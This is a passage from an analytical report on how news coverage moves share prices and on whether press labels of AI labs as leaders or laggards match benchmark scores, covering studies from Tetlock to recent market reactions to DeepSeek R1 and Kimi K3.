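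The balance of opinion in the posts also moved about 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles took. This need not conflict with the lack of effect on attitudes at Focus Online, because the articles may have prompted people who already agreed with them to speak up. King and colleagues argued that politicians respond to public discussion, but they did not measure official action such as hearings, bills or votes, and AI was not among their 11 policy areas.

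Another agenda-setting question is whether attention to one danger of AI reduces attention to others. Critics of warnings about human extinction have argued that these distract people from harms that AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI in different ways. Those that presented it as a catastrophic threat increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried participants more throughout.

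In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. That qualifier is sensible. People answering a survey can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but a legislative committee has limited time for hearings, so the two could compete for that time even if they do not compete for the public's concern.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also argue, partly from their own message testing, that people respond more to immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damaged relationships, than to extinction. Some of them work for groups that campaign on AI and so have a practical interest in which messages work.

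### Investors, researchers and legislators

None of these experiments compared coverage calling a lab the leader with coverage calling it a laggard, and none presented AI as a race between companies or countries. Their participants were households, newspaper readers and social media users, whereas the effect of AI coverage on investment and policy depends more on the few people who manage large funds, have rare technical skills or write laws.

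Musolff and colleagues came closest to studying investors, but their participants were members of the public judging invented companies for small rewards. To test professionals, a researcher could give fund managers the same figures for two labs, assign the labels at random and ask what each lab is worth. Fund managers might well react less than the public, because they have their own data and lose money when they are wrong. But they might still read the same figures differently depending on which label they saw, as the households did with the spending forecasts.

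The effect of the label "leader" is harder to test on engineers choosing an employer, because the label may give them accurate information about their future colleagues and the value of their shares. An experiment would have to give every engineer the same facts and vary only the label. If the label alone attracted applicants, it could become accurate over time, because the lab that journalists called the leader would hire better staff.

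King and colleagues' design could be applied to legislators by changing only the outcome measured. Outlets could publish articles about the AI race in randomly chosen weeks, and researchers could count the questions legislators ask about it. Experimenters can't easily randomise the news that professional investors trade on, so researchers have instead looked for circumstances that vary it roughly at random, such as the rota that determined which columnist wrote a newspaper's daily market report.

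## Studies of news coverage and share prices before the AI boom

Much of the evidence on whether news coverage moves share prices comes from one Wall Street Journal column, "Abreast of the Market", which explained each day's moves in the US stock market. Its writers rarely had news of their own. They began work shortly before the market closed and collected opinions from traders and strategists, mostly by telephone, so share prices probably already reflected any facts in the column. Any effect the column had on prices therefore likely came from its tone.

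### A pessimism score for a newspaper column

In *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (2007), Tetlock measured that tone from January 1984 to September 1999. A computer program counted how many words in each column fell into each of 77 categories, such as words with a negative outlook or words implying weakness. Many of these counts rise and fall together, so he used principal components analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most from day to day. He called this combination pessimism because it was high when a column had many words about bad prospects, weakness, failure and falling. He took each year's weights from the previous year's columns, so the score used only information traders could have had at the time.

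He then compared the score with the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, over the next five trading days. He allowed for recent price changes, trading volume, volatility, the day of the week and the 1987 crash. A one-standard-deviation rise in pessimism predicted that the Dow would be 8.1 basis points lower the next day and would regain 6.8 basis points over the following four. On a $10,000 investment, that is a loss of about $8 followed by a gain of nearly $7. The remaining loss of 1.3 basis points was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

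The Dow's recovery suggests that the column conveyed mood rather than information. Noise-trader theory predicts a dip followed by a recovery, whereas real bad news would have lowered the Dow permanently and stale news would not have moved it.

Two of Tetlock's other results fit the same theory. Trading volume rose after unusually gloomy or cheerful columns, as it would if badly informed and well-informed investors were trading with each other. Pessimism also lowered share prices for longer at small companies, whose shares individuals are more likely to own. These shares lost about five basis points more than large companies' shares over the following week and did not regain them.

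Traders who read the column late could also cause a delayed fall, so he repeated the test with prices from 10 a.m. the day after the column came out, when most traders had had a chance to read it. The fall was still 6.2 basis points, and most of it still reversed.

Tetlock calculated that buying the Dow after columns with few negative words, and selling it short after columns with many, would have earned 4.4 basis points a day, or 7.3% a year, before trading costs. The strategy required trading almost daily, and trading costs might well have exceeded 4.4 basis points each time. The mispricing could have lasted for years, despite being predictable, because it was too small for traders to profit from correcting it.

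Share prices also influenced the column. After a 1% fall in the Dow, pessimism in the next day's column was higher by about 6% of a standard deviation. Tetlock controlled for past price changes, but he could not rule out that the same mood affected both the column and the prices. Traders who were gloomy at the close may have told the columnist so and then sold shares the next morning, in which case the column would have predicted the fall without causing any of it.

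### Rotas, blizzards and strikes

Dougal, Engelberg and colleagues (2011), in *Journalists and the Stock Market*, used the rota of columnists to test whether the "Abreast of the Market" column itself affected share prices. Twenty-five journalists wrote most of the columns between 1970 and 2007, with three sharing the work in a typical month. Some were habitually gloomier than others. If the Dow tended to do worse after one journalist's columns than after another's, inside information could hardly explain the difference, since no columnist could know more than the whole market year after year.

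Adding the columnist's identity to the standard variables improved predictions of the Dow's next move by roughly a third. Adding how each journalist tended to respond to recent price changes improved them by about another third. Some columnists seemed to amplify the market's recent moves, and others to dampen them.

An editor might have given the column to a particular journalist after a bad day, which would reintroduce reverse causality. Dougal and colleagues therefore predicted each column's author from past schedules, which are unrelated to what the market is about to do. In the second half of 1972, for example, a journalist called Hillery wrote on 21 of the 26 Mondays, while Rosenberg wrote on all but four of the Fridays. The results were somewhat weaker with this method but remained statistically significant.

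This is the best evidence that the way journalists describe events moves prices, because the events are the same whichever journalist is on duty. But the effect is small. The standard variables explain very little of the Dow's daily movement, well under 1% in Tetlock's data, so explaining a third more adds little. Dougal and colleagues estimate the influence of a bullish or bearish columnist at a few basis points.

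Engelberg and Parsons (2009), in *The Causal Impact of Media in Financial Markets*, tested whether local newspaper coverage of earnings announcements affects local trading. They used announcements by companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, and trades made between 1991 and 1996 by households with accounts at a discount broker. They grouped the households around 19 cities, each with its own daily paper, and compared trading after the same announcement when, for example, the Denver paper reported it and the Houston paper did not. Local coverage raised local trading by nearly 50%.

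A local newspaper may cover a company because local investors already care about it. Engelberg and Parsons tested for this in two ways. First, they looked at days when blizzards or hailstorms were likely to have disrupted newspaper deliveries. The link between local coverage and local trading disappeared on those days, although the papers printed as much financial news as usual. Second, they compared the timing of stories and trading. About 40% of local stories appeared on the first day after a company's announcement, 50% on the second and the rest on the third. Trading on the first day rose only in places where the story ran that day.

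These tests are convincing evidence that the stories affected trading, but they do not show that the stories moved prices. Coverage increased households' buying somewhat more than their selling, but each purchase required a seller, and a few thousand private investors rarely set the share price of an S&P 500 company.

Newspaper strikes offer a similar test at the scale of a country. In *The Media and the Diffusion of Information in Financial Markets*, Peress examined national strikes in several countries and found that trading volume fell by 12% on strike days. Returns varied 7% less from one share to another, while the market's overall return did not change. He also found that newspapers pass on the previous day's news. He concluded that the press makes markets more efficient by getting information to more investors.

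Peress's result is the strongest support in this literature for the view that coverage informs readers. Prices of individual companies moved apart less when there were no newspapers, as we would expect if readers were learning facts that distinguish one company from another. The result is compatible with Tetlock's, because a column can report yesterday's facts and also affect investors' mood enough to move prices by a few basis points. But readers who overreacted to stories about particular companies would also push those companies' prices apart, so the spread alone does not show whether readers were learning or overreacting.

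### Recessions and bad days

The tone of news seems to affect share prices more when readers are living through a recession. García (2012), in *Sentiment during recessions*, counted positive and negative words in two New York Times financial columns from 1905 to 2005. A one-standard-deviation rise in pessimism lowered the Dow the next day by 12 basis points during recessions and 3.5 during expansions. Larger price swings in recessions explain only part of the gap. The Dow's daily standard deviation was 141 basis points in recessions and 94 in expansions, so the effect was about 8.5% of a standard deviation in recessions and 3.7% in expansions.

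García's explanation is that anxious people rely more on what others tell them. His evidence for a reversal is weaker than Tetlock's because the Dow's recovery in recessions, about half of its fall over the next four days, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Some of what the New York Times printed in 1932, for example, may have been new information to many readers.

García later studied the opposite question, how prices affect the columns. For *The kinks of financial journalism* (2018), he added "Abreast of the Market" to the New York Times columns, giving him 76,537 articles. A 1% move in the Dow shifted the tone of the columns written that evening by nearly half a standard deviation. Tetlock's figure of 6% is much smaller because it measures the influence of the day before, after the market's latest move has already affected the column.

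Falls in the Dow affected the tone of the columns more than rises did. Tone was about 0.4 standard deviations more negative after a 3% fall than after a 1% fall, but little more than 0.1 standard deviations more positive after a 3% rise than after a 1% rise. The effect of falls lasted several days, while that of rises soon faded. The pattern was much the same in the 1920s as in the 1990s, and for most of the individual journalists García examined.

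García took this as evidence against the idea, associated with Shiller, that journalists generally hype rising markets. John Authers, then a Financial Times columnist, suggested that journalists are more afraid of leading readers into a loss than of making them miss a gain. If the same pattern holds for AI, a company whose shares have just fallen would attract more "laggard" coverage than a company whose shares have risen by the same amount would attract "leader" coverage. But the columns García studied were about the whole market, and reporters who profile a fast-growing company may have different habits.

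### Whether the effect has lasted

Investors in 2026 do not rely on the morning paper for news, so an effect from the 1990s may no longer exist. Lachana and Schröder (2025), in *Investor sentiment and stock returns*, repeated García's analysis on his New York Times data for successive periods, using the S&P 500 instead of the Dow. They also examined the Wall Street Journal's market column from 2006 to 2020 and about 76,000 articles from Seeking Alpha, a website where private investors and fund managers publish their views.

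| Source of the tone | Period | Next-day change in the S&P 500 after a one-standard-deviation rise in pessimism (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1930–1944 | −22.3 |
| New York Times | 1945–1959 | −9.7 |
| New York Times | 1960–1974 | −2.3 |
| New York Times | 1975–1989 | −1.8 |
| New York Times | 1990–2005 | −2.5 |
| Wall Street Journal | 2006–2020 | −4.7 |
| Seeking Alpha | 2006–2020 | −9.2 |

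None of the three New York Times figures after 1960 is statistically significant, and the Wall Street Journal figure is only marginally so. Lachana and Schröder concluded that faster sources such as television and the internet had taken over from print.

García had come to the opposite conclusion. He estimated the effect separately for each recession and expansion, found that four of the five largest estimates came from the second half of the century, and judged that new media had not weakened it. The two studies may disagree largely because they divide up time differently. A 15-year period since 1960 consists mostly of expansions, when the effect is small in García's data too, while estimates for single recessions rest on few days and can be large by chance. Tetlock's results also don't fit a steady decline, because he found a larger effect in 1992–1999 than in 1984–1991. The effect of print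 was probably strong before 1960 and has probably been small and irregular since.

Lachana and Schröder investigated why Seeking Alpha did better. The number of articles did not explain it, because a single randomly chosen article a day still predicted returns, although the effect was much smaller. Strong language seemed to matter, because when they kept only articles with as few emotive words as the Wall Street Journal's, the effect fell to 1.6 basis points and was no longer significant.

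Their result also depended on timing, which leaves it open to doubt. They matched each day's return with articles published since the previous day's close, including those published while the market was open. Those articles had an effect of 12.5 basis points, while articles from outside trading hours had an effect of only 3 basis points, which was not significant. People writing during trading hours can already see how the market is doing, so much of the advantage of social media could be reverse causality. When they removed articles with phrases such as "this morning", the effect was still 7.8 basis points, but a falling market can make writers more negative even if they don't mention it. They did not claim that Seeking Alpha moves the market. They thought its readers had too little money for that, and that the site reflects a mood that exists elsewhere.

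In the most recent study, *Quantitative Analysis of Media Bias and Stock Price Dynamics* (August 2026), Verma, Dhanuka and colleagues examined whether the pandemic had changed the relationship between news coverage and the share prices of individual companies. They collected 6.28 million headlines from 2015 to 2025 and narrowed them to 90,579 about important events at 26 large US companies. A language model scored each headline for its tone towards the company it named.

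Neither the average tone nor the companies' returns shifted to a lasting new level after the start of 2020. Verma and colleagues found that, in weekly data pooled across the companies, neither tone nor returns helped predict the other. Among individual companies, tone predicted returns for Uber, and returns predicted tone for Goldman Sachs. The researchers concluded that the link is real but limited to particular companies.

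Chance is a simpler explanation. Testing 26 companies in both directions makes 52 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold two or three would show a link even if none existed. Verma and colleagues found more links when they split each company's history at the point where its coverage or returns had shifted most, but splitting the data also adds tests.

The 2026 study's weekly data could not have detected the effect that Tetlock found, because a one-day fall of 8.1 basis points followed by a recovery of 6.8 within the week leaves almost nothing in a weekly return. The 2026 result therefore does not refute Tetlock's, but it suggests that headlines have little lasting influence on the share price of a large, heavily covered company. That counts against the view that journalists' opinions of Alphabet or Microsoft keep those companies' shares mispriced for months.

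### Daily tone and a 17% fall

These effects are all far smaller than the price moves that have drawn attention to AI news. Nvidia's shares fell 17%, or 1,700 basis points, in one day in January 2025. That is about 210 times Tetlock's 8.1 basis points, and nearly 70 times the gap of about 25 basis points between the Dow's returns after the gloomiest 5% of columns and after the most cheerful 5%.

The comparison is not quite fair, because Tetlock's figure is for an index and Nvidia's is for a single share. An index of 30 companies moves less than its members because good and bad news about them partly cancels out. Dividing each move by its normal daily standard deviation adjusts for this. The Dow's daily standard deviation is about 1%, so Tetlock's effect is 0.08 standard deviations. If a single share has a daily standard deviation of 3%, a fall of 17% is about 5.7 standard deviations, still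 about 70 times Tetlock's effect.

Ordinary variation in the tone of daily coverage therefore cannot explain falls of that size. It might account for a few basis points of a typical day's movement, which would be very hard to detect in a single share. But these studies measured the tone of routine columns, and a story that nearly every investor reads on the same weekend could have a much larger effect.

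### EntreMed and the dot-com names

A clear example of such a story appeared on a Sunday in May 1998, when the New York Times reported on two experimental drugs that shrank tumours in mice by cutting off their blood supply. The drugs belonged to EntreMed, a small company that had sales of $4.8 million the year before and had not made a profit since its founding in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*. Its shares had closed at about $12 on the Friday. On Monday they opened at $85 and closed at just under $52, more than four times Friday's price.

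The Sunday article contained almost nothing new. The journal Nature had published the results more than five months earlier, and several newspapers, including the New York Times itself, had reported them at the time.

Strickland reported in the trade publication BioWorld that investors traded 23.5 million EntreMed shares on the Monday, although the company had only 12.3 million. Many buyers must have sold within hours. David Steinberg, an analyst who already recommended the shares, had expected them to reach $22 and said the price had probably risen too fast.

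The price fell a long way from $85, but it did not soon return to $12 as it would have after a textbook overreaction. In each of the following three weeks the shares still closed above $30, and other biotechnology shares rose with them. At least part of the rise was surely a response to the prominence of the story, because it is hard to see how the same facts could have justified $85 on Monday morning and $52 that afternoon. Someone who believes that coverage informs investors could still argue that the earlier reports had reached too few of them, and that the front-page story corrected a price that had been too low.

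EntreMed is also a single case, famous because it was so extreme. Engelberg and Parsons pointed out that however carefully researchers examine such a case, they can never be certain they have accounted for everything else that affected demand for the shares.

The economists Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that adopted names ending in ".com" or similar during the internet boom, in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74 percentage points more than expected. The gain was about as large for companies that had little to do with the internet as for those whose business depended on it.

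Companies with real internet businesses did not gain more than the others. They should have if investors were reading the new name as a sign of a new strategy and paying more for a move into a growing market. The study is the closest historical parallel to a "leading lab" label because share prices responded to a category rather than to anything the companies had earned or built. The difference is that these companies chose their own labels, whereas journalists decide which AI lab to call the leader.

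The gains after the name changes did not reverse during the study period, but it is hard to believe that a new name carried real information about a company with no internet business. Internet shares fell together from March 2000, so their collapse is weak evidence about the effect of the names.

EntreMed was worth about $150 million before the article, so a modest number of excited buyers could multiply its share price. Doing the same to Alphabet or Nvidia would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and large funds and analysts follow both companies closely. In the AI boom, the shares most exposed to this kind of enthusiasm are probably those of small companies that announce a move into AI.

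## How coverage ranked the labs against their measured capability

Readers can in principle check a journalist's claim that a lab is the leader. Researchers have studied how often the press covers each AI company, in what tone and whom it quotes, but no published study seems to have coded articles by whether they call a lab a leader or a laggard. Testing those labels therefore means taking them from individual articles and comparing them with independent capability scores, a cruder method than Tetlock's in his work on newspaper columns.

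### Who gets covered and who gets quoted

In *The Hype Index*, Cao, Wunkaew and Geman (2025) collected news about the S&P 100, an index of about 100 of the largest US companies, from December 2023 to April 2025. They defined a company's "hype" as its share of all the articles. Technology companies received 19.3% of the coverage, led by Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia. They also divided each sector's share of coverage by its share of total market value. Technology averaged 0.52, the lowest of 11 sectors, meaning its share of coverage was about half its share of market value.

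That seems to count against the idea that the press hyped technology companies, but the measure is partly circular. If excited coverage pushed up technology share prices, it also raised the sector's market value, which lowered the ratio. The index also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no listed shares.

Sanchis (2026) also covered the private labs in *Perceptions of AI*, a study for the media-measurement firm CARMA. She analysed 6,006 articles that 500 outlets published between January and June 2026. OpenAI received 21% of the coverage of AI companies, Anthropic 17%, Google 16%, xAI (the maker of Grok) 6%, Meta 4% and DeepSeek 2%. Anthropic's share was 4% in 2025, and Sanchis attributes the rise to the company's public disputes with the US government over export controls and military uses of AI. The amount of coverage is therefore a poor guide to which lab journalists think has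 the best models.

Some capable labs receive almost no coverage. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether chatbots play down their makers' scandals, using news stories about each company. Finke and Casper started with 5,653 New York Times articles and links from Hacker News, a site where programmers share and vote on stories, dating from April 2024 to April 2026. They found only 14 about Z.ai and 13 about Moonshot, the Chinese companies behind the GLM and Kimi models, and dropped both from the study.

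Most content analyses measure the tone of AI coverage in general, and their results differ by place and period. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to extract the moral of each of 8,924 English-language articles about AI from 2022 to September 2024. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from China, India and the Middle East to have a cautionary moral. Adjusting for how negative each article was reduced the gap to 5 points. North American newspapers were even more negative about other subjects than about AI, so a gloomy article about a lab may reflect the newspaper's general negativity more than the lab's position.

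Tone also depends on whom journalists quote. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of reporting by six British outlets for the Reuters Institute at Oxford. According to Nielsen's later summary, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products or announcements, and 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in the New York Times's AI stories in early 2024 worked in commercial technology. In Sanchis's sample, 55% of the commentators were chief executives or other senior managers.

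*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) studied 208 articles published in three US newspapers in the year to June 2022. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Some of that gap probably reflects the subject, since a reporter writing about a failure will look for critics. The study also found that extravagant claims were rare, and that the articles more often expressed disappointment with AI.

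On the day a lab releases a model, the lab itself supplies most of the quotes and test results. Chan warned in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that people use those test results to decide which labs are "ahead". If journalists do the same, they would tend to call whichever lab released a model most recently the leader.

### The changing leader

The research group Epoch AI keeps the best independent record of which lab was ahead. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, and gives more weight to success on hard ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 161.3 in April 2026, about 1.3 points a month.

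Axios set out the order of leaders in late April 2026, and The Business Times' report that August extends it into the summer.

| Period | Ahead according to coverage | Highest score on the Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| August to mid-November 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Winter 2025–26 | Google | Google for 23 days, then OpenAI |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Late April 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
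| Summer 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic from 9 June, almost level with OpenAI |

Between the release of Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and that of GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, media coverage put Google in the lead, then Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's dated list of record-holders, Google had the top model for 23 of those 156 days and OpenAI for the other 133. From GPT-5's release in August 2025 to 9 June 2026, OpenAI led for 283 of 306 days. OpenAI's models kept replacing one another at the top, so counting changes of model exaggerates how often the lead passed between labs. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that a model typically stayed on top for about seven weeks.

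The labels fit the index badly partly because Axios judged each leader by different criteria. It credited Google with better models and more cash, Anthropic with higher revenue from businesses and a viral coding tool, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with high benchmark scores. Each reason is defensible, but a reporter who changes criteria will find more changes of leader than one who doesn't.

OpenAI's lead was also small. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new model, and Epoch AI scores them at 155.6 and 155.9, a gap worth about a week of progress. Epoch's margins of error are much wider than that, typically about ten points from end to end. Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, had Anthropic first in March 2026, with 1,503 points to OpenAI's 1,481, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). On Arena's scale, a lead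 of 22 points means that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 0.53

A story that Anthropic led the field in the spring was therefore reasonable, but the difference would have been hard to notice in use.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, the news site ProPakistani reported that the model had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point on the Epoch index, giving Anthropic its first lead there in two years. In another version of Epoch's scores, GPT-5.5 Pro is still ahead by 0.3 points. Epoch revises scores as it adds tests, so a reporter could have named either model as the leader. Later in the year, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the next pair of models 53 points each on its own index (*GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*).

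Predictions made from these rankings quickly went out of date. In April 2026 the newsletter writer limitlessft, in *The Two-Horse Race*, called Anthropic and OpenAI the only AI companies that mattered. Pejic also wrote about a two-horse race in December, but between Anthropic and Google.

### How far behind the laggards were

A gap in points is easier to understand as a gap in time. The table therefore shows when a rival first released a model with a higher score than each lab that coverage usually placed behind. It uses Epoch's scores up to 16 June 2026.

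| Lab | Model and release date | Score | First rival above that score | Months behind at release | Months behind on 16 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | Under 1 | 4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 4 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May 2026 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6 | 7 |
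| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 151.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 24 April 2026 | 149.7 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 9 | 10 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta, 17 April 2026 | 148.9 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8 | 10 |

The results are approximate, because a half-point change in a score can shift the matching date by months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models about four months and eight points behind the best closed ones since January 2026. At 1.3 points a month, though, an eight-point gap would be about six months.

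A lab's gap behind the best models widens by a month every month until its next release, then suddenly shrinks, so descriptions of a lab can quickly become outdated. In December 2025, Axios' *Why AI's winners won't be decided by benchmarks* described Meta as being in the middle of a "massive reboot" after its Llama models fell behind. This was fair, since Meta was about 19 months behind the best models by the following February. Muse Spark then cut the gap to four months and put Meta within half a point of Google's best model. That same month, *The Two-Horse Race* asked when readers had last used one of Meta's models.

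Journalists who reported in January 2025 that a Chinese lab had nearly caught up were right. DeepSeek's R1, released that month, was only about two months behind the trend in the best scores, whereas the company had trailed by about a year in December. By June 2026, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot all had models that scored higher than DeepSeek's best, but Moonshot and Z.ai hardly appeared in the news that Finke and Casper collected. This omission may have misled American readers more than any label did, because it made Chinese progress seem to depend on a single company.

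### Google's three years as a laggard

Google's reputation for being behind began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and grew on 8 February 2023, after an advertisement for its newly announced chatbot, Bard, showed it making a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8% that day, reducing the company's value by about $100 billion. A single wrong answer was weak evidence about Google's prospects, since every chatbot of the time made such mistakes, but investors may have seen it as a sign that Google was rushing. By mid-May the shares were above their price before the mistake, but technology shares had risen generally, so this is only weak evidence that investors overreacted.

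Over the next three years, those who declared Google behind included one of its engineers and its former chief executive, Bergen and Purnell wrote. These critics were right at first about the quality of public models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it led the Epoch index for roughly a year. Google responded by merging its AI work under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and concentrating on models that could compete with OpenAI's.

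The label later became outdated more than once. In May 2024 a new Gemini model moved Google from about seven months behind the trend in the best scores to slightly ahead of it. In June 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146.2, less than a point below OpenAI's o3, which had come out two months earlier. Google then released nothing better for five months, while OpenAI released GPT-5. The day before Gemini 3 came out, Google was again about seven months behind, and the release put it first. The reports from those three years were therefore accurate in some months and wrong in others.

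Media coverage described Google's products fairly in 2023, but it described the company's research poorly throughout and was a poor forecast of the next three years. Google had pioneered the technology underlying ChatGPT, and DeepMind's work on protein folding had won a Nobel prize, although it contributed little to profits. Google also had its own chips, a large store of data and plenty of cash.

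Coverage of Google's comeback overcorrected in one respect. Gemini 3 topped Arena's rankings, but Google was still behind in other ways. Google said 650 million people used the Gemini app, while OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 93 million downloads a month to Gemini's 73 million, and Google's cloud business was still third, behind Amazon's and Microsoft's.

Alphabet's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion between mid-October and 25 November 2025. Part of the rise came before Gemini 3, and it had several other causes. Warren Buffett's company had taken a $4.9 billion stake, Anthropic had agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips, and Google had avoided a break-up in a US monopoly case. Bergen and Purnell wrote that Google avoided the break-up partly because of the perceived threat from new AI companies. If so, the perception that Google was vulnerable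 contributed to a ruling that raised its share price.

On 25 November, a day after a report that Meta might buy Google's chips, Alphabet's shares rose by as much as 3.2%, while Nvidia's fell by as much as 5.5% and those of OpenAI's backer SoftBank reached a two-month low. In early December, Vlastelica (2025) reported in *OpenAI goes from stock market savior to burden as AI risks mount* that shares connected to Alphabet had gained 146% that year, compared with 74% for those connected to OpenAI. Both groups had far outperformed the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, which was up 22%, although investors were now selling shares in OpenAI's partners heavily.

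Vlastelica dated the doubts about OpenAI to August, when GPT-5 met a mixed reception even though it had just set a new record on Epoch's index. Investors who cared only about which lab had the best model should not have turned against OpenAI because of GPT-5. They may have expected a bigger improvement, which would fit the theory that people become too optimistic after good news and are then disappointed by results that are merely good. But investors also had reasons unrelated to model quality. The bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI's spending plans up to 2033 exceeded its revenue by about $207 billion.

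OpenAI declared an internal "code red" and regained the top of the index on 11 December. If the split in share prices had come only from which lab led the index, much of it should then have reversed, but worries about OpenAI's debts and spending would have lasted beyond one good release. In February 2026 Reuters still described Alphabet as the stock market's leader, which favours the financial explanation, although investors could also have been slow to notice that OpenAI had retaken the lead.

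### Whether test scores are the right yardstick

All these comparisons assume that benchmarks measure what matters. Axios argued in December 2025 that business models and balance sheets are at least as important. Benchmarks also become too easy. According to Stanford HAI, models come close to the maximum score within months on tests designed to be hard for years. Once several labs are near the maximum, the test can no longer separate them, and an index has to rely on newer tests that may favour a different lab.

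Different tests also produce different rankings. Arena's voters placed xAI second in March 2026, eight points behind Anthropic and one ahead of Google, but in April the Epoch index had xAI eight months behind. *DAYJOB*, from the training-data company Surge AI, tests models as tax preparers. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 passed 6% of attempts, xAI's Grok 4.7 passed 5%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 3.2%. The differences are small, but they give an accounting firm little reason to consider Meta behind. Epoch warns that a specialised model can be very good in its field and still receive a low score.

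Benchmarks also don't measure customer use or revenue. ChatGPT's share of use on mobile phones fell from 69% in January 2025 to about 45% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 15% to 25%, according to figures from the tracking firm Apptopia quoted by The Improbability Company. OpenAI's lead was shrinking fast, but it was still ahead on this measure while journalists were calling Google the leader. Anthropic led in revenue from businesses in the spring, and it reached its end-of-2026 revenue target of $30 billion a year eight months early.

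The best measure depends on what the reader has to decide. Investors should care most about future profits, so a reporter who called Anthropic the leader because of its sales told them something more useful than its position on the Epoch index. An official who wants to know which lab is likely to be the first to build a dangerous system needs the capability scores, and OpenAI narrowly led on those in the spring of 2026.

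## How share prices reacted to AI news

In theory, a new AI model should move share prices only as far as it changes the profits investors expect. If the story about the model also moves prices, two models with the same story should cause similar reactions, even when their effects on expected profits differ. Two Chinese releases come close to testing this, DeepSeek's R1 on 20 January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Both times, the news was that a Chinese lab had almost caught up with the best American ones.

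### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank, compares share prices around the two releases. It measures each change between closing prices one trading day apart in January 2025 and two trading days apart in July 2026.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
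| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| US semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |

The US market as a whole fell by the same amount in January 2025 and July 2026, but the heaviest losses were among chipmakers the first time and other Chinese labs the second.

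Taboga reads the January 2025 fall in share prices as a response to news about costs. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (the short pieces of text that labs bill by) for R1, while o1-preview, OpenAI's nearest equivalent, was priced at $60. DeepSeek also put the computing cost of training R1's base model at $5.6 million, compared with outside estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If a lab could build a top model for so little, analysts had overestimated how many chips the industry would buy, which was bad for Nvidia. Meta, a very large buyer of chips, gained 1.9%.

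Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 needed many more tokens than most models to reach an answer. Running all the tests in Artificial Analysis's index cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of 29%, and K3 ran at about half GPT-5.6 Sol's speed. Investors therefore learned that another company could sell a model close to the best at close to the usual price. That matters most to companies that sell little besides models. Zhipu had made the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 overtook it, and Zhipu's shares fell by more than a third in two days.

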